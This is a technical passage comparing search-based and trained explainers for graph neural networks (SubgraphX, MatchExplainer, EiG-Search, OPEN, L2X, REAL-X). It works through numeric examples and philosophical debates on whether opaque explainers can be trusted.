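In principle, a training-free explainer could run the target model on every subset of the graph's edges and keep the one with the best score. Each added edge doubles the number of subsets, so 20 edges have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. Molecules in the older MUTAG dataset average about 20 bonds, so explaining one would take 17 minutes at one millisecond per run. Molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset average about 31 bonds, which gives 2.1 billion subsets and takes 25 days. Limiting explanations to at most ten of the 31 bonds doesn't help enough, because it still leaves 76 million subsets, which take 21 hours.

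An explainer can safely leave out edges that cannot affect the GNN's output. When a GNN labels a single node, messages along certain nearby edges never reach that node within the GNN's few layers. *GNNShap* (Akkas and Azad, 2024) drops these edges before estimating a Shapley value for each remaining edge. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, this removes an average of 78 edges per explanation for a two-layer GNN. But when the GNN labels a whole molecule, every bond can affect the result, so this step removes no edges.

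There may be no efficient way to guarantee the best explanation. *SliceGX* (2025) describes an explainer that works through a GNN layer by layer. Checking whether a given subgraph counts as an explanation takes polynomial time, but generating the explanations is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The proof covers the layer-by-layer task, and explaining only the final layer is a special case that could be easier. Practical explainers therefore test a tiny share of the subsets and may miss the best one.

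### SubgraphX: removing one node at a time

SubgraphX, introduced in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method borrowed from programs that play Go. The root of the search tree is the full graph. Each branch removes one node along with its edges. If this splits the graph, the search keeps only the largest piece, so every candidate is connected. A walk from the root ends at a *leaf*, a subgraph small enough to serve as an explanation. SubgraphX makes 20 walks and returns the leaf with the highest score.

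At each step of a walk, it considers at most 12 removals and chooses the removal $a$ that maximises

$$Q(a) + \lambda\,R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)}.$$

$R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph that remains after the removal. $C(a)$ is the number of earlier walks that made the same removal at this point, and $Q(a)$ is the average score of the leaves they reached. The constant $\lambda$, which Yuan and colleagues set to 5 or 10, controls how strongly the search favours removals it has rarely tried.

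Suppose three removals, A, B and C, leave subgraphs that score 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, and $\lambda$ is 5. On the first walk all the counts are zero, so the formula gives zero for each removal and the program must break the tie another way. Suppose it picks A and ends at a leaf that scores 0.40. On the second walk, A gets $0.40 + 5 \times 0.30 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.15$ and B, still untried, gets $5 \times 0.25 = 1.25$, so the search picks B. If that leads to a leaf that scores 0.20, the values for the third walk are 1.46 for A, 1.08 for B and 0.71 for C, so the search returns to A.

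The scores come from a version of the Shapley value in which the whole subgraph counts as one player. The other players are the nodes near it, within as many edges as the GNN has layers. SubgraphX draws a random group $S_t$ of these nodes, runs the GNN on the group with and without the subgraph, and averages the difference over $T = 100$ draws:

$$\text{Score}(G_S) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_y(S_t \cup G_S) - f_y(S_t)\big].$$

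If the GNN gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.80 for a nitro group plus four ring atoms, and 0.30 for the four ring atoms alone, that draw contributes 0.50. Hidden atoms keep their bonds but have all their features set to zero, because GNNs are very sensitive to changes in structure. Yuan and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the GNN's output on the subgraph alone, but argue that it misses how the subgraph interacts with the rest of the molecule.

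Atoms farther away are never drawn, so their features are zero in every run. They are left out because their messages cannot reach the subgraph. But the GNNs that Yuan and colleagues explain on molecules then pool all the atoms by taking the maximum of each number in the embeddings, and a distant atom's value can still exceed a near one's. Leaving out the distant atoms appears to have little effect. When they drew from all the atoms, with ten times as many draws, the average Fidelity+ was 0.53, compared with 0.55 when they drew only from nearby atoms.

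Most of the computation goes into scoring subgraphs. Cutting a molecule of 25 atoms down to 15 takes at most ten removals. With 12 options at each step and 200 GNN runs to score each option, one walk needs up to 24,000 runs. Twenty walks need up to 480,000, or fewer if the walks overlap. Those runs score at most 2,400 subgraphs, out of 33 million subsets of 25 atoms. For a molecule of 20 bonds, an exhaustive search using a score that takes one GNN run would need only about twice as many runs as the 480,000 above.

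Requiring an explanation to be connected makes it easier to read but rules out some good explanations. In 1,3-dinitrobenzene, the two nitro groups sit on different ring carbons. To return both groups, SubgraphX must also include the three carbons that link them, whether or not the GNN used those carbons. Lu and colleagues make this objection using a closely related molecule.

### MatchExplainer: comparing graphs of the same class

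Wu and colleagues observe that graphs of one class often share a motif, as many mutagenic molecules share the nitro group. MatchExplainer therefore compares the graph being explained with reference graphs for which the GNN predicts the same class, using the GNN's own node embeddings. Two atoms have similar embeddings if the GNN treats them and their surroundings alike.

For each reference graph, MatchExplainer computes the distance from every node of the graph being explained to every node of the reference. It selects the closest pair, adds the node from the graph being explained to the explanation, and excludes both nodes from later matches. It repeats this until the explanation has $K$ nodes.

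Take a chain of four nodes, a–b–c–d, and a reference chain of three, p–q–r. To keep the arithmetic short, let each embedding be a single number: 0.4, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 for a to d, and 1.0, 1.3 and 2.4 for p to r. The distances are then:

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| d | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The closest pair is b and q, at a distance of 0.1. Without row b and column q, the smallest distance left is 0.4, between d and r. For $K = 2$, the candidate is therefore {b, d}, with a total distance of 0.5.

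Pairing b with p and c with q would have been a better match, with a total of only 0.4, but the procedure had already used q. The procedure is *greedy*, meaning it takes the best option at each step and never goes back, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss the global optimum. The candidate also has no edges, because b and d are not neighbours and the procedure does not require the chosen nodes to be connected. This freedom does help with dinitrobenzene, where MatchExplainer can return the two nitro groups without the ring.

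MatchExplainer could avoid the error introduced by its greedy shortcut if it matched nodes exactly, though each reference graph would take longer to match. It minimises a sum of distances between paired nodes, and standard algorithms for assignment problems can find the exact minimum of such a sum in polynomial time. Wu and colleagues justify the shortcut on the grounds that graph matching is NP-hard. That is true when edges have to correspond as well as nodes, but the distance they minimise does not require edges to correspond.

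MatchExplainer then runs the GNN on the candidate. Suppose there are two classes and the GNN predicts the full chain's class with a probability of 0.90. If the probability of that class is only 0.45 for {b, d}, the label changes and MatchExplainer discards the candidate. Two other reference graphs might produce the candidates {b, c} and {c, d}, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. Both keep the label, so MatchExplainer keeps both and removes each in turn from the full chain. If the probability falls to 0.35 without {b, c} and to 0.60 without {c, d}, the drops are 0.55 and 0.30, and MatchExplainer returns {b, c} because its removal causes the larger drop.

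The final test also protects against a weakness of the matching, which doesn't use graphs from the other class and so can't distinguish a motif that marks the class from one that is merely common. Carbon rings, for example, occur in both mutagenic and harmless molecules, so ring atoms have close counterparts in almost any reference graph. Removing a ring that the GNN doesn't use should barely change the probability, so that ring would lose to a better candidate if the list contains one.

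Wu and colleagues define the drop using the graph's true class, although they choose the reference graphs by predicted class. The two classes are the same when the GNN is right. When the GNN is wrong, the search looks for the part of the graph that supports the correct label, which the GNN did not predict. Someone investigating a mistake would want the predicted class instead.

### EiG-Search: ranking the edges first

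EiG-Search, by Lu and colleagues, scores every edge once and then considers only explanations made of the top edges. The score of edge $e$ is

$$s(e) = \frac{f_y(G) - f_y(G \setminus e)}{|A - A^{e}|},$$

where $A^{e}$ is the adjacency matrix with that edge set to zero. Lu and colleagues call this a *linear gradient* because it is the slope of a straight line between two points: the model's output with the edge and its output without it. In an ordinary molecular graph the denominator is the same for every bond, so the ranking depends only on how far the probability falls when the bond disappears.

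The search then goes down the ranking. It tests the top two edges, the top three and so on, up to all but one, and keeps the set with the highest value of Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−. The full graph's probability cancels out of this difference, which leaves

$$f_y(G_S) - f_y(G \setminus G_S),$$

the probability on the explanation minus the probability on everything else.

In a graph with five edges, the model might give the predicted class a probability of 0.85 from the top two edges alone and 0.20 from the other three. The score is the difference, 0.65. With the top three edges, the probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.08, for a score of 0.89. If the last two edges are evidence for the other class, adding one of them to the explanation lowers its probability, perhaps to 0.93, and raises the probability from the remaining edge to 0.12, so the score falls to 0.81. EiG-Search therefore returns three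 edges, and no one has to set that number in advance.

If those last two edges had no effect on the GNN, the sets of three and four edges would have the same score. The algorithm replaces its best set only when the new score is strictly higher, so it would return the set of three. But the score doesn't penalize size, so a meaningless gain of 0.001 would be enough to add the fourth edge.

For a graph of 20 edges, the ranking takes 21 runs of the GNN and the search takes 36, for a total of 57. This total grows in proportion to the number of edges. The search needs so few runs because it tests only 18 of the roughly one million subsets of edges. Each tested subset contains the one before it, so if the ranking puts an important edge near the bottom, only the largest subsets include it.

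This can happen when the graph contains the same evidence twice. Suppose the GNN gives dinitrobenzene a probability of 0.95, and still gives 0.93 if either nitro group is removed, but only 0.10 if both are. Removing one nitrogen–oxygen bond might then lower the probability by 0.01, while removing an unimportant ring bond might lower it by 0.04. The ring bond would rank higher, although the nitro groups determine the prediction. Lu and colleagues present the linear gradient as a fix for gradients that vanish where the output has levelled off. It helps with a single edge, because it compares the edge's presence with its complete absence, but not when another part of the graph can substitute for that edge. Their formula also works for sets of edges, and applying it to both nitro groups at once would reveal the large drop, but the algorithm scores each bond separately.

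### Which steps a reader can replay

The survey *Graph Learning* (2025) calls search a "white-box" strategy, in contrast to explainers that generate subgraphs with a trained network. This is accurate for the procedure, because a reader who has the target model can repeat the search and see why one candidate beat another. The reader still has to accept the settings and the numbers the model outputs.

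| Explainer | What a reader can replay | What the developers chose | What the target model supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | the walks and, with the same random draws, the scores | which nodes to consider removing, $\lambda$, the number of walks and draws, the size limit | probabilities |
| MatchExplainer | the distances, the pairing, the label check and the removal test | the reference graphs, the distance measure, the size $K$ | node embeddings and probabilities |
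| EiG-Search | the edge scores, the ranking and every top-$k$ test | the score that picks the final set | probabilities |

The search settings can change the explanation. When SubgraphX limits its candidates for removal to the 12 nodes with the fewest neighbours, it starts at the ends of a molecule's branches. When it limits them to the 12 with the most, it tends to break the molecule apart and reach a small subgraph sooner. On 50 molecules, Yuan and colleagues found that the second rule was five times faster but lowered the average Fidelity+ from 0.66 to 0.61. *From Text to Graph* (2025), which applies SubgraphX to graphs made from sentences, reports that poor settings can produce subgraphs too large to be informative. It uses an automatic optimiser to choose the settings, which gives the reader a second search to check.

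For MatchExplainer, the reference set matters most. To save time on graphs made from handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues used a random tenth of the available references. Using all of them raised the rate at which explanations recovered the original prediction, averaged over explanation sizes, from 93.8% to 97.2%. Adding references cannot lower this rate, because each one adds a candidate. If no candidate keeps the label, the list stays empty, and the published algorithm does not specify what to return.

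SubgraphX's randomness comes from the draws it uses to estimate Shapley scores. Lu and colleagues object that tree search makes its explanations vary between runs, but in the published algorithm the search always takes the highest-valued removal. If the contributions in those draws have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.02, so two leaves with nearly equal scores can easily swap ranks. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but no more accurate. Akkas and Azad concede that they have no guarantee for the Shapley values their own sampling produces.

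MatchExplainer has no random step once the reference set is fixed, but it relies more heavily on the target model's learned embeddings. A reader can verify that two embeddings are 0.1 apart without knowing what the numbers in them represent. SubgraphX and EiG-Search need only the model's outputs on altered graphs, so they also work when the model's owner does not share its internals.

Later search-based explainers keep much of this method. The algorithm in *SliceGX* builds a set of nodes for each layer and selects candidates that keep the subgraph connected. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) still uses SubgraphX as its baseline.

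### OPEN: a trained explainer with a non-parametric stage

A method's name can mislead readers about where its explanations come from. *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) presents OPEN, which begins with a "Non-Parametric Analysis Framework" meant to prepare the explainer for graphs that differ from the training data.

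This stage groups the training graphs without producing explanations. It describes the structure of each graph, for example by how many neighbours the nodes have, and sorts the graphs into $K$ groups using K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It then does the same with the node features. Zhang and colleagues call the groups *environments* and treat them as samples of the different kinds of graph that the GNN might be given.

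The explanations come from neural networks that OPEN trains afterwards. One, NodeVAE, converts node embeddings into a form that should depend less on the environment. Another, GVAG, outputs a probability for each node and edge. During training, OPEN samples subgraphs using these probabilities and runs the target GNN on them. Training makes a subgraph more likely if the GNN gives it the same label as the full graph, and less likely otherwise. This resembles the score-function gradient in INVASE. The full loss is a weighted sum of eight terms of this and other kinds, and the developers choose the weights.

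OPEN tests subgraphs on the target model, as a search-based explainer does, but it does so during training and stores what it learns in network weights. For a new graph, the trained networks supply the probabilities. The clustering stage also keeps the cluster centres computed from the training graphs and uses them to classify new graphs. OPEN is therefore a trained explainer, and Zhang and colleagues list it among "Learning & Prediction" methods.

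The clustering still matters, because in a test on synthetic graphs the GNN's label changed on 65% of explanations when there was only a single environment, up from 23%. The claim that OPEN needs no access to the GNN's internals is less convincing, since Zhang and colleagues also describe using the target GNN to produce the node embeddings.

### Several explanations for one prediction

In the toy example, MatchExplainer found two subgraphs that preserved the prediction, {b, c} and {c, d}. This is common, because different reference graphs may share different parts with the graph being explained. Wu and colleagues conclude that a GNN can reach the same correct prediction from several subgraphs of equal size.

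Overlapping candidates are weak evidence that a prediction has several distinct explanations. If node c alone were enough for the prediction, any pair that includes c might pass, and {b, c} and {c, d} would be the same explanation with a different unnecessary node added. *Zorro* (2021) provides a stricter test. It describes a greedy search for a small set of nodes and features that reaches a required level of fidelity. A recursive version repeats the search on what is left, so each new explanation shares nothing with the earlier ones. For about half of the 300 nodes tested, it found between two and ten explanations, each of which would lead the model to the same decision.

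When an explainer returns just one subgraph, the user learns at most that this subgraph is enough for the prediction, not that the GNN ignored the rest of the graph. Suppose a chemist worries that a GNN has learned to associate mutagenicity with chlorine atoms because of how the data was collected. An explanation that contains a nitro group and no chlorine doesn't rule this out, since the chlorine might also be enough for the prediction. For the same reason, two explainers that return different subgraphs may both be right.

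Which of several valid explanations the user sees depends on the scoring rule. In the dinitrobenzene example, the predicted probability is 0.95 for the full molecule, 0.93 without one nitro group and 0.10 without either. One nitro group with three ring atoms may score about as well on Fidelity− as both nitro groups, because either candidate can preserve the prediction. MatchExplainer's removal test separates them clearly, because removing one group lowers the probability by 0.02 and removing both lowers it by 0.85. With a limit of six atoms, it would therefore choose the pair, provided that matching against some reference graph had produced the pair as a candidate. With a limit of three, no candidate can contain both groups, so every drop is close to zero and small irregularities in the GNN's output determine which candidate is chosen.

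A search-based explainer can show alternative explanations with little extra computation. MatchExplainer already has a list of candidates that passed the label check, and SubgraphX has a score for every leaf it reached. EiG-Search could remove its first explanation from the graph and search again, as Zorro's recursive version does. PGExplainer has no such list, so if it gives high scores to the bonds of both nitro groups, the user cannot tell from the scores whether the GNN's prediction depends on having both groups or whether either one would be enough.

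## Whether an explainer has to be understandable itself

PGExplainer's score of 1.5 for a bond is no easier to explain than the GNN's prediction that the molecule is mutagenic, because both come from layers of fitted weights. Two of the papers that propose search-based explainers treat this as a defect of trained explainers. In their conclusion, Wu and colleagues contrast MatchExplainer with the popular use of "a parameterized network that lacks interpretability". Lu and colleagues object that methods that require training "usually train a secondary black-box", and they call training-free methods more transparent and therefore more reliable.

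Both papers assert this without measuring it. Their experiments score explanations by how well they preserve the GNN's prediction, how much of a planted motif they recover and how long they take to produce. Neither team tested whether people understand a search better than a selector, or whether people who understand their explainer make fewer mistakes with it.

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

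1. People need an explainer because they cannot understand how the target model reaches its predictions.
2. A trained explainer is a neural network, and people cannot understand how it reaches its explanations either.
3. An explanation helps people understand the target model only if they also understand how the explainer reached it.
4. Therefore, a trained explainer does not help people understand the target model.

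Whether people can understand a trained explainer depends on the kind of function its developers fit. Lu and colleagues say that trained explainers are "usually" opaque, and the qualifier is necessary. Kosan and colleagues call the explainers they benchmark "deep-learning models themselves". But they describe GraphLime and PGM-Explainer as fitting a simple, interpretable model around one prediction, and Lu and colleagues list both among the methods that require training. The linear estimator mentioned earlier, which scores image regions, is also readable.

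Neither paper states premise 3, but the argument fails without it. If people can learn something from an explanation without knowing how the explainer produced it, an explainer that is itself a black box may be harmless.

### Checking a result without knowing where it came from

People can check many results without knowing how anyone found them. Someone who claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97 might have found the factors by trial, by a clever method or by luck, but one multiplication is enough to check the claim. Similarly, a referee can check each step of a proof without knowing what led the author to it.

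The same can hold for an explanation. Suppose a selector that nobody understands returns the two nitro groups of dinitrobenzene. The user can check them by running the GNN twice more, once on the nitro groups alone, which gave a probability of 0.90 in the earlier example, and once on the rest of the molecule. The results would be the same if SubgraphX or a chemist had picked the nitro groups. Checking also takes far less computation than searching, since SubgraphX may need hundreds of thousands of runs.

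This reply also has a philosophical version. *Internalists* about knowledge hold that a justified belief needs reasons that the believer can state, while *externalists* hold that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can say how the process works. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, uses externalism to defend *post hoc* methods, which explain a model after its training. The defence relies on evidence that explainers work, such as technical robustness, expert judgement and acceptance by scientific communities, rather than on a claim that they are transparent. Oh adds that human experts also explain their intuitive judgements after the fact, and that researchers can probe a network's internal states far more systematically than a mind's.

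Unlike a complete proof, which establishes the whole theorem, running the GNN on the nitro groups establishes only that they are enough for the prediction. Other claims about the same explanation take much more computation to check. Confirming that no smaller subgraph would be enough, for example, might require testing millions of them. Oh cites related complexity results showing that, for most non-trivial models, producing explanations that are both interpretable and exactly faithful is typically NP-hard or worse. So a user can often verify with little computation that an explanation is good enough, but not that it is the best.

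Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, separate two tests that scientists rely on. A reliability check compares the model's predictions with what happens in the world, and a faithfulness check compares the explanation with the model. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect results on both would not show that the model works the way the phenomenon does, because neither check takes the phenomenon's structure as an input.

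For example, a GNN might label every molecule correctly, and a faithful explanation might show that it relies on nitro groups. A chemist could not conclude from this alone that nitro groups cause mutations, because the GNN could be relying on something that merely accompanies the cause. The chemist would also need theory or experiments from outside the model. Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model is enough for someone who only wants predictions, but they object to claims about mechanism.

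### Four conditions for using an opaque explainer

None of these papers lists conditions under which an opaque explainer is safe to use, but four follow from the comparison with proofs and its limits. An opaque explainer does no harm if

1. someone checks the explanation against the target model,
2. the checker did not train together with the explainer,
3. the check uses inputs on which the target model behaves normally, and
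4. the explanation claims no more than the check tests.

Each explanation has to be checked individually, because some can be wrong even when the explainer is accurate on average. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers an explanation model that is right 90% of the time. One in ten of its explanations is wrong, and a user who doesn't know which ones cannot trust any of them. Running the target model on each explanation shows which ones fail.

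An average may also be a poor guide to the inputs that matter most. Wu and colleagues suggest that explainers such as PGExplainer learn from graphs that the GNN labels correctly and so cannot explain its mistakes, which developers often want explained. Their evidence is indirect. They trained GNNs on graphs after removing the parts that PGExplainer rated unimportant. For one type of GNN, accuracy fell from 0.619 to 0.604 on graphs made from photographs but barely changed on molecules. The drop may simply mean that PGExplainer selects parts badly on all kinds of graphs.

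L2X's predictor cannot serve as an independent check on the selector, because the two are trained jointly, which lets the selector encode the prediction in its choice of features. PGExplainer's selector can be checked with the GNN it explains, since the GNN's weights stay fixed while the selector trains.

Kosan and colleagues suggest a fix for other problems, but it would break this condition. They found that explanations often changed when they altered a graph slightly, and that GNNs retrained on what was left after removing the explanations could often still predict the labels. They suspect this happens because the explainer is applied only after the GNN has finished training, and suggest training the two jointly. That might make explanations more stable, but the GNN could then learn to predict labels from which parts of a graph the explainer selects, so running it on an explanation would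 no longer be an independent check. Developers would need a separate model to check explanations, perhaps one trained on random parts of graphs, like FastSHAP's surrogate.

A search-based explainer can also break the condition, even though it has no weights to train. Wu and colleagues also propose MatchDrop, which improves a GNN's accuracy by training it on subgraphs selected by MatchExplainer. If someone then used MatchExplainer to explain that GNN, the GNN would already have been trained on the kind of subgraph it was meant to evaluate. Wu and colleagues keep 95% of each graph, so the effect is probably small, but it could grow if they kept less.

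Even an independent check is uninformative if the target model behaves erratically on the check's inputs. Lu and colleagues compute Fidelity+ by deleting only the explanation's edges, because deleting its nodes as well could leave edges with a missing endpoint and cause "unexpected behaviors" in the GNN. But a nitro group cut off from its ring is still an out-of-distribution input. If the GNN gives it a probability of 0.90, the GNN may have recognised the nitro group, or it may classify most small fragments as mutagenic. The user can find out by running the GNN on random fragments of the same size. If those also score about 0.90, the nitro group's score is not evidence that the GNN recognised it.

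Both kinds of explainer make such accidents more likely, because a search picks the highest-scoring of many candidates and training pushes a selector towards whatever scores well. If the GNN gives some odd fragment far too high a probability, either procedure is more likely to select it than a chemist choosing by hand.

Rudin gives an example of an explanation that goes beyond what was tested. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether people released from prison will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the first model's predictions. Comparing the two models' outputs would confirm that they agree, but not that the first model relies on race.

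Rudin thinks this may have happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, which Rudin considers unproven. She proposes calling such results "trends" or "summaries of predictions", which would limit the claim to what the comparison tests. This problem is harder for explainers that describe a language model's internal state in sentences, because one sentence can make several claims that no single test covers.

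A claim about the world has to be checked against evidence from the world. Oh describes how Klein and colleagues used explanations of models that detect type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Guided by these explanations, the researchers measured how far the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin, lay from fat cells. After accounting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the islets of people with diabetes lay closer to fat cells. This finding rests on measurements of tissue, so it doesn't depend on whether the explanations were faithful. It is only an association, though, and the idea that signals from the fat cells impair the islets remains a hypothesis.

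### Search does not explain the target model's scores

Search-based explainers usually run the target model on their candidates, which builds much of the checking into the procedure. This gives them no advantage with unnatural inputs or excessive claims.

Replaying the search also doesn't explain the numbers it uses. In the earlier example with five edges, a reader can repeat every step EiG-Search took to choose three of them, but still won't know why the GNN outputs 0.97 for those three and 0.08 for the other two. Explainers are needed to answer that kind of question.

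EiG-Search's explanation can leave the reason for a prediction unclear, for example when the search is run for the opposite class. With two classes, each probability is 1 minus the other, so every edge's score changes sign and the ranking reverses. The search would now return the two edges it had left out. The probability of the harmless class would be 0.92 for those two edges and 0.03 for the other three, a difference of 0.89, as before. The search could return this explanation whether the GNN treats those two edges as evidence that the molecule is harmless or classifies anything without a nitro group as harmless, regardless of those two edges.

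Rudin makes a similar complaint about *saliency maps*, which highlight the regions of an image that mattered to a network. In her example, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" in the same picture look almost the same. The maps show a user which part of the image the network uses, but not how the network uses it. She also criticises researchers for showing explanations only for the correct class, which hides this problem.

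### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's objection extends beyond trained explainers. She argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand directly, and denies that this always reduces accuracy. For example, she reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts arrests as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She makes the claim most strongly for structured data with meaningful features, and acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

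She begins her argument against explanations by stating that "Explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be equivalent to that model, and people could use the explanation instead. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere.

This depends on her definition of an explanation as a separate model that imitates the black box, and a mask doesn't imitate anything. It is exactly true that the GNN in the example gives the nitro groups a probability of 0.90, although we can't infer anything from this about other molecules. Masks from either a selector or a search can therefore avoid being false, but they are badly incomplete, and her point about the husky and the flute applies to both kinds.

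Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin by pointing out that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists routinely use *idealisations*, deliberate distortions in a theory or model. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* gives a similar answer to the objection that post hoc explanations are mere rationalisations. Its example is LIME, which fits a simple model to a black box's behaviour around one input. The article argues that LIME works much like an idealised scientific model, which can help people understand something while misrepresenting parts of it.

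How much this reply helps depends on what the user knows about the distortion. A physicist who ignores friction knows what the calculation leaves out and can estimate how much it matters for a sledge on ice. Oh defends approximate explanations on the similar condition that people remain aware of where the explanations depart from the truth. Someone who uses a trained explainer without checking its results doesn't have that knowledge. Idealisation is also a poor defence in the case of the prison model, where the explanation replaces age and criminal history with race instead of simplifying how the model uses them.

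Rudin also objects that when something goes wrong, people have to "troubleshoot two models rather than one", a problem that affects trained explainers more than search. Suppose an explainer highlights a carbon ring in a molecule that the GNN classifies as mutagenic. If the GNN assigns the ring alone a low probability of being mutagenic, and removing the ring doesn't change the prediction, the explainer highlighted the wrong part. If the prediction does depend on the ring, the GNN may have learned something that its developers should correct.

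The check can therefore locate the fault without anyone understanding the explainer, but repairing the explainer is harder. With EiG-Search, a developer can review the edge scores and might find that a second nitro group made the bonds of the first look unimportant. PGExplainer has no such steps to review, so the developer may have to change the training data or the objective, retrain the selector and see whether the fault is gone.

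## How a trained explainer can hide the answer in its choice of features

L2X and INVASE train a selector together with the predictor that evaluates its masks. The predictor can therefore learn to infer the class from the selector's choice of features, regardless of their values. Researchers call this *encoding*.

Suppose each input has four features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the class is the number of ones among features 3 and 4. There are three classes, and features 1 and 2 are irrelevant. An explanation ought to show both feature 3 and feature 4, because neither is enough alone. But the selector sees the whole input, so it can work out the class itself and signal it by keeping feature 1, 2 or 3:

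| Input | Class | Feature kept | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, hidden, hidden, hidden |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | hidden, 0, hidden, hidden |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | hidden, hidden, 1, hidden |

The predictor now classifies every input correctly from the position of the visible feature. In the second row, it would give the same answer if feature 2 were 1. Knowing only that feature 2 is 0 leaves the probabilities of the three classes at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, the same as with no information. A user who trusts the explanation will conclude that feature 2 led to the prediction.

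The training objective favors this code. At 0.1 per feature, the penalty is 0.2 for showing features 3 and 4 but 0.1 for the code, which gives equally good predictions. A code that kept no features for class 1 would lower the penalty further, since an empty mask is also a signal.

### Why training favours the code

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves in two lemmas that the problem extends beyond this example. The first applies when the input determines the class with certainty and there are at least as many features as classes. In that case, a jointly trained explainer with a size penalty keeps at most one feature when its loss is minimized. With ten features, for example, ten masks keep exactly one, so each of up to ten classes can have its own mask. The selector identifies the class and outputs the matching mask, and the predictor only has to learn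 which mask goes with which class. Keeping another feature would add to the penalty without improving the predictions.

The condition of certainty holds whenever developers use the target model's predicted class as the label, assuming the model always gives the same input the same class. If they use its probabilities, as L2X does, the mask has to encode more information, but an image of 784 pixels has 307,721 masks that keep at most two pixels, and each could stand for a different set of class probabilities.

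The second lemma concerns *control flow features*, which matter only because they determine which other features matter. One example is troponin, a blood protein that doctors measure to detect heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, a scan of the heart is informative about the risk of death. If troponin is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A jointly trained selector can use the troponin value to decide whether to keep only the heart scan or only the X-ray. The predictor can infer whether troponin was abnormal from which image it receives, so including troponin would only add to the penalty. The proof requires each branch to use a different set of features, because otherwise the mask would not reveal the branch.

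Both lemmas describe the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. So if a jointly trained explainer does not encode the answer in its choice of features, the only reason may be that its training was incomplete.

### Training the predictor on random masks

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues train a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on random masks, much as FastSHAP trains its surrogate. A coin toss decides whether to keep each feature, and training maximises

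$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log q\big(y \mid m(x, r)\big)\big],$$

where $r$ is the random mask and $m(x,r)$ is the masked input. For the input in the second row of the table, a well-trained EVAL-X would return 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, because it has learned to use only the values it sees. An older evaluation method, ROAR, retrains a predictor on the masks that the explainer produces, so the new predictor can simply learn the code.

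The same idea can prevent encoding during training. In Jethani and colleagues' explainer, REAL-X, the predictor trains only on inputs whose features are masked at random. The selector learns to choose features that help this predictor, with a penalty for each feature it keeps. Because the predictor never trains on the selector's masks, it cannot learn a code from them.

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and a control called BASE-X, which uses the same gradient method and form of penalty as REAL-X but trains both networks jointly. They tested the methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on three synthetic datasets with 11 features each. In the synthetic datasets, the sign of the last feature determines which group of other features produces the label.

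| Method | MNIST accuracy, own predictor | MNIST accuracy, EVAL-X | Synthetic data: branching feature selected | Synthetic data: share of selected features that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 24.3–61.5% | 19.0–22.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 37.6–47.2% | 1.1–3.1% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 24.5–35.0% | 1.1–1.6% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 100% | 2.6–10.7% |

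L2X reached 96.0% accuracy on MNIST by keeping a single pixel per image, often a black one in the background. EVAL-X scored 11.4% on the same pixels, about the same as guessing among ten digits. This gap is evidence that L2X encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

The gap between L2X's 11.4% and REAL-X's 86.7% is harder to interpret, because no single pixel could identify a digit and REAL-X keeps many more pixels. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels with accuracy within 5% of a model that saw the whole image. This rule favours codes, since a code needs few pixels. BASE-X is a closer comparison for REAL-X, although its penalty was twice as high.

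EVAL-X is also less reliable for small explanations. During training, its random masks almost always keep between 350 and 434 of the 784 pixels, so it practically never sees a one-pixel input. Jethani and colleagues checked its accuracy by training a separate model for every subset of features, which is impossible for images but feasible for the synthetic data, where 11 features have only 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X scored the explanations slightly too low. REAL-X came first on all three synthetic datasets whether the explanations were scored by EVAL-X or by the separate models, but the order of L2X and INVASE differed on one dataset.

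On one synthetic dataset, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for BASE-X (last column of the table). Jethani and colleagues attribute the extra false selections to the requirement that REAL-X's predictor also work on random masks. L2X's rate was higher because it kept a fixed four features on that dataset, even when only three mattered.

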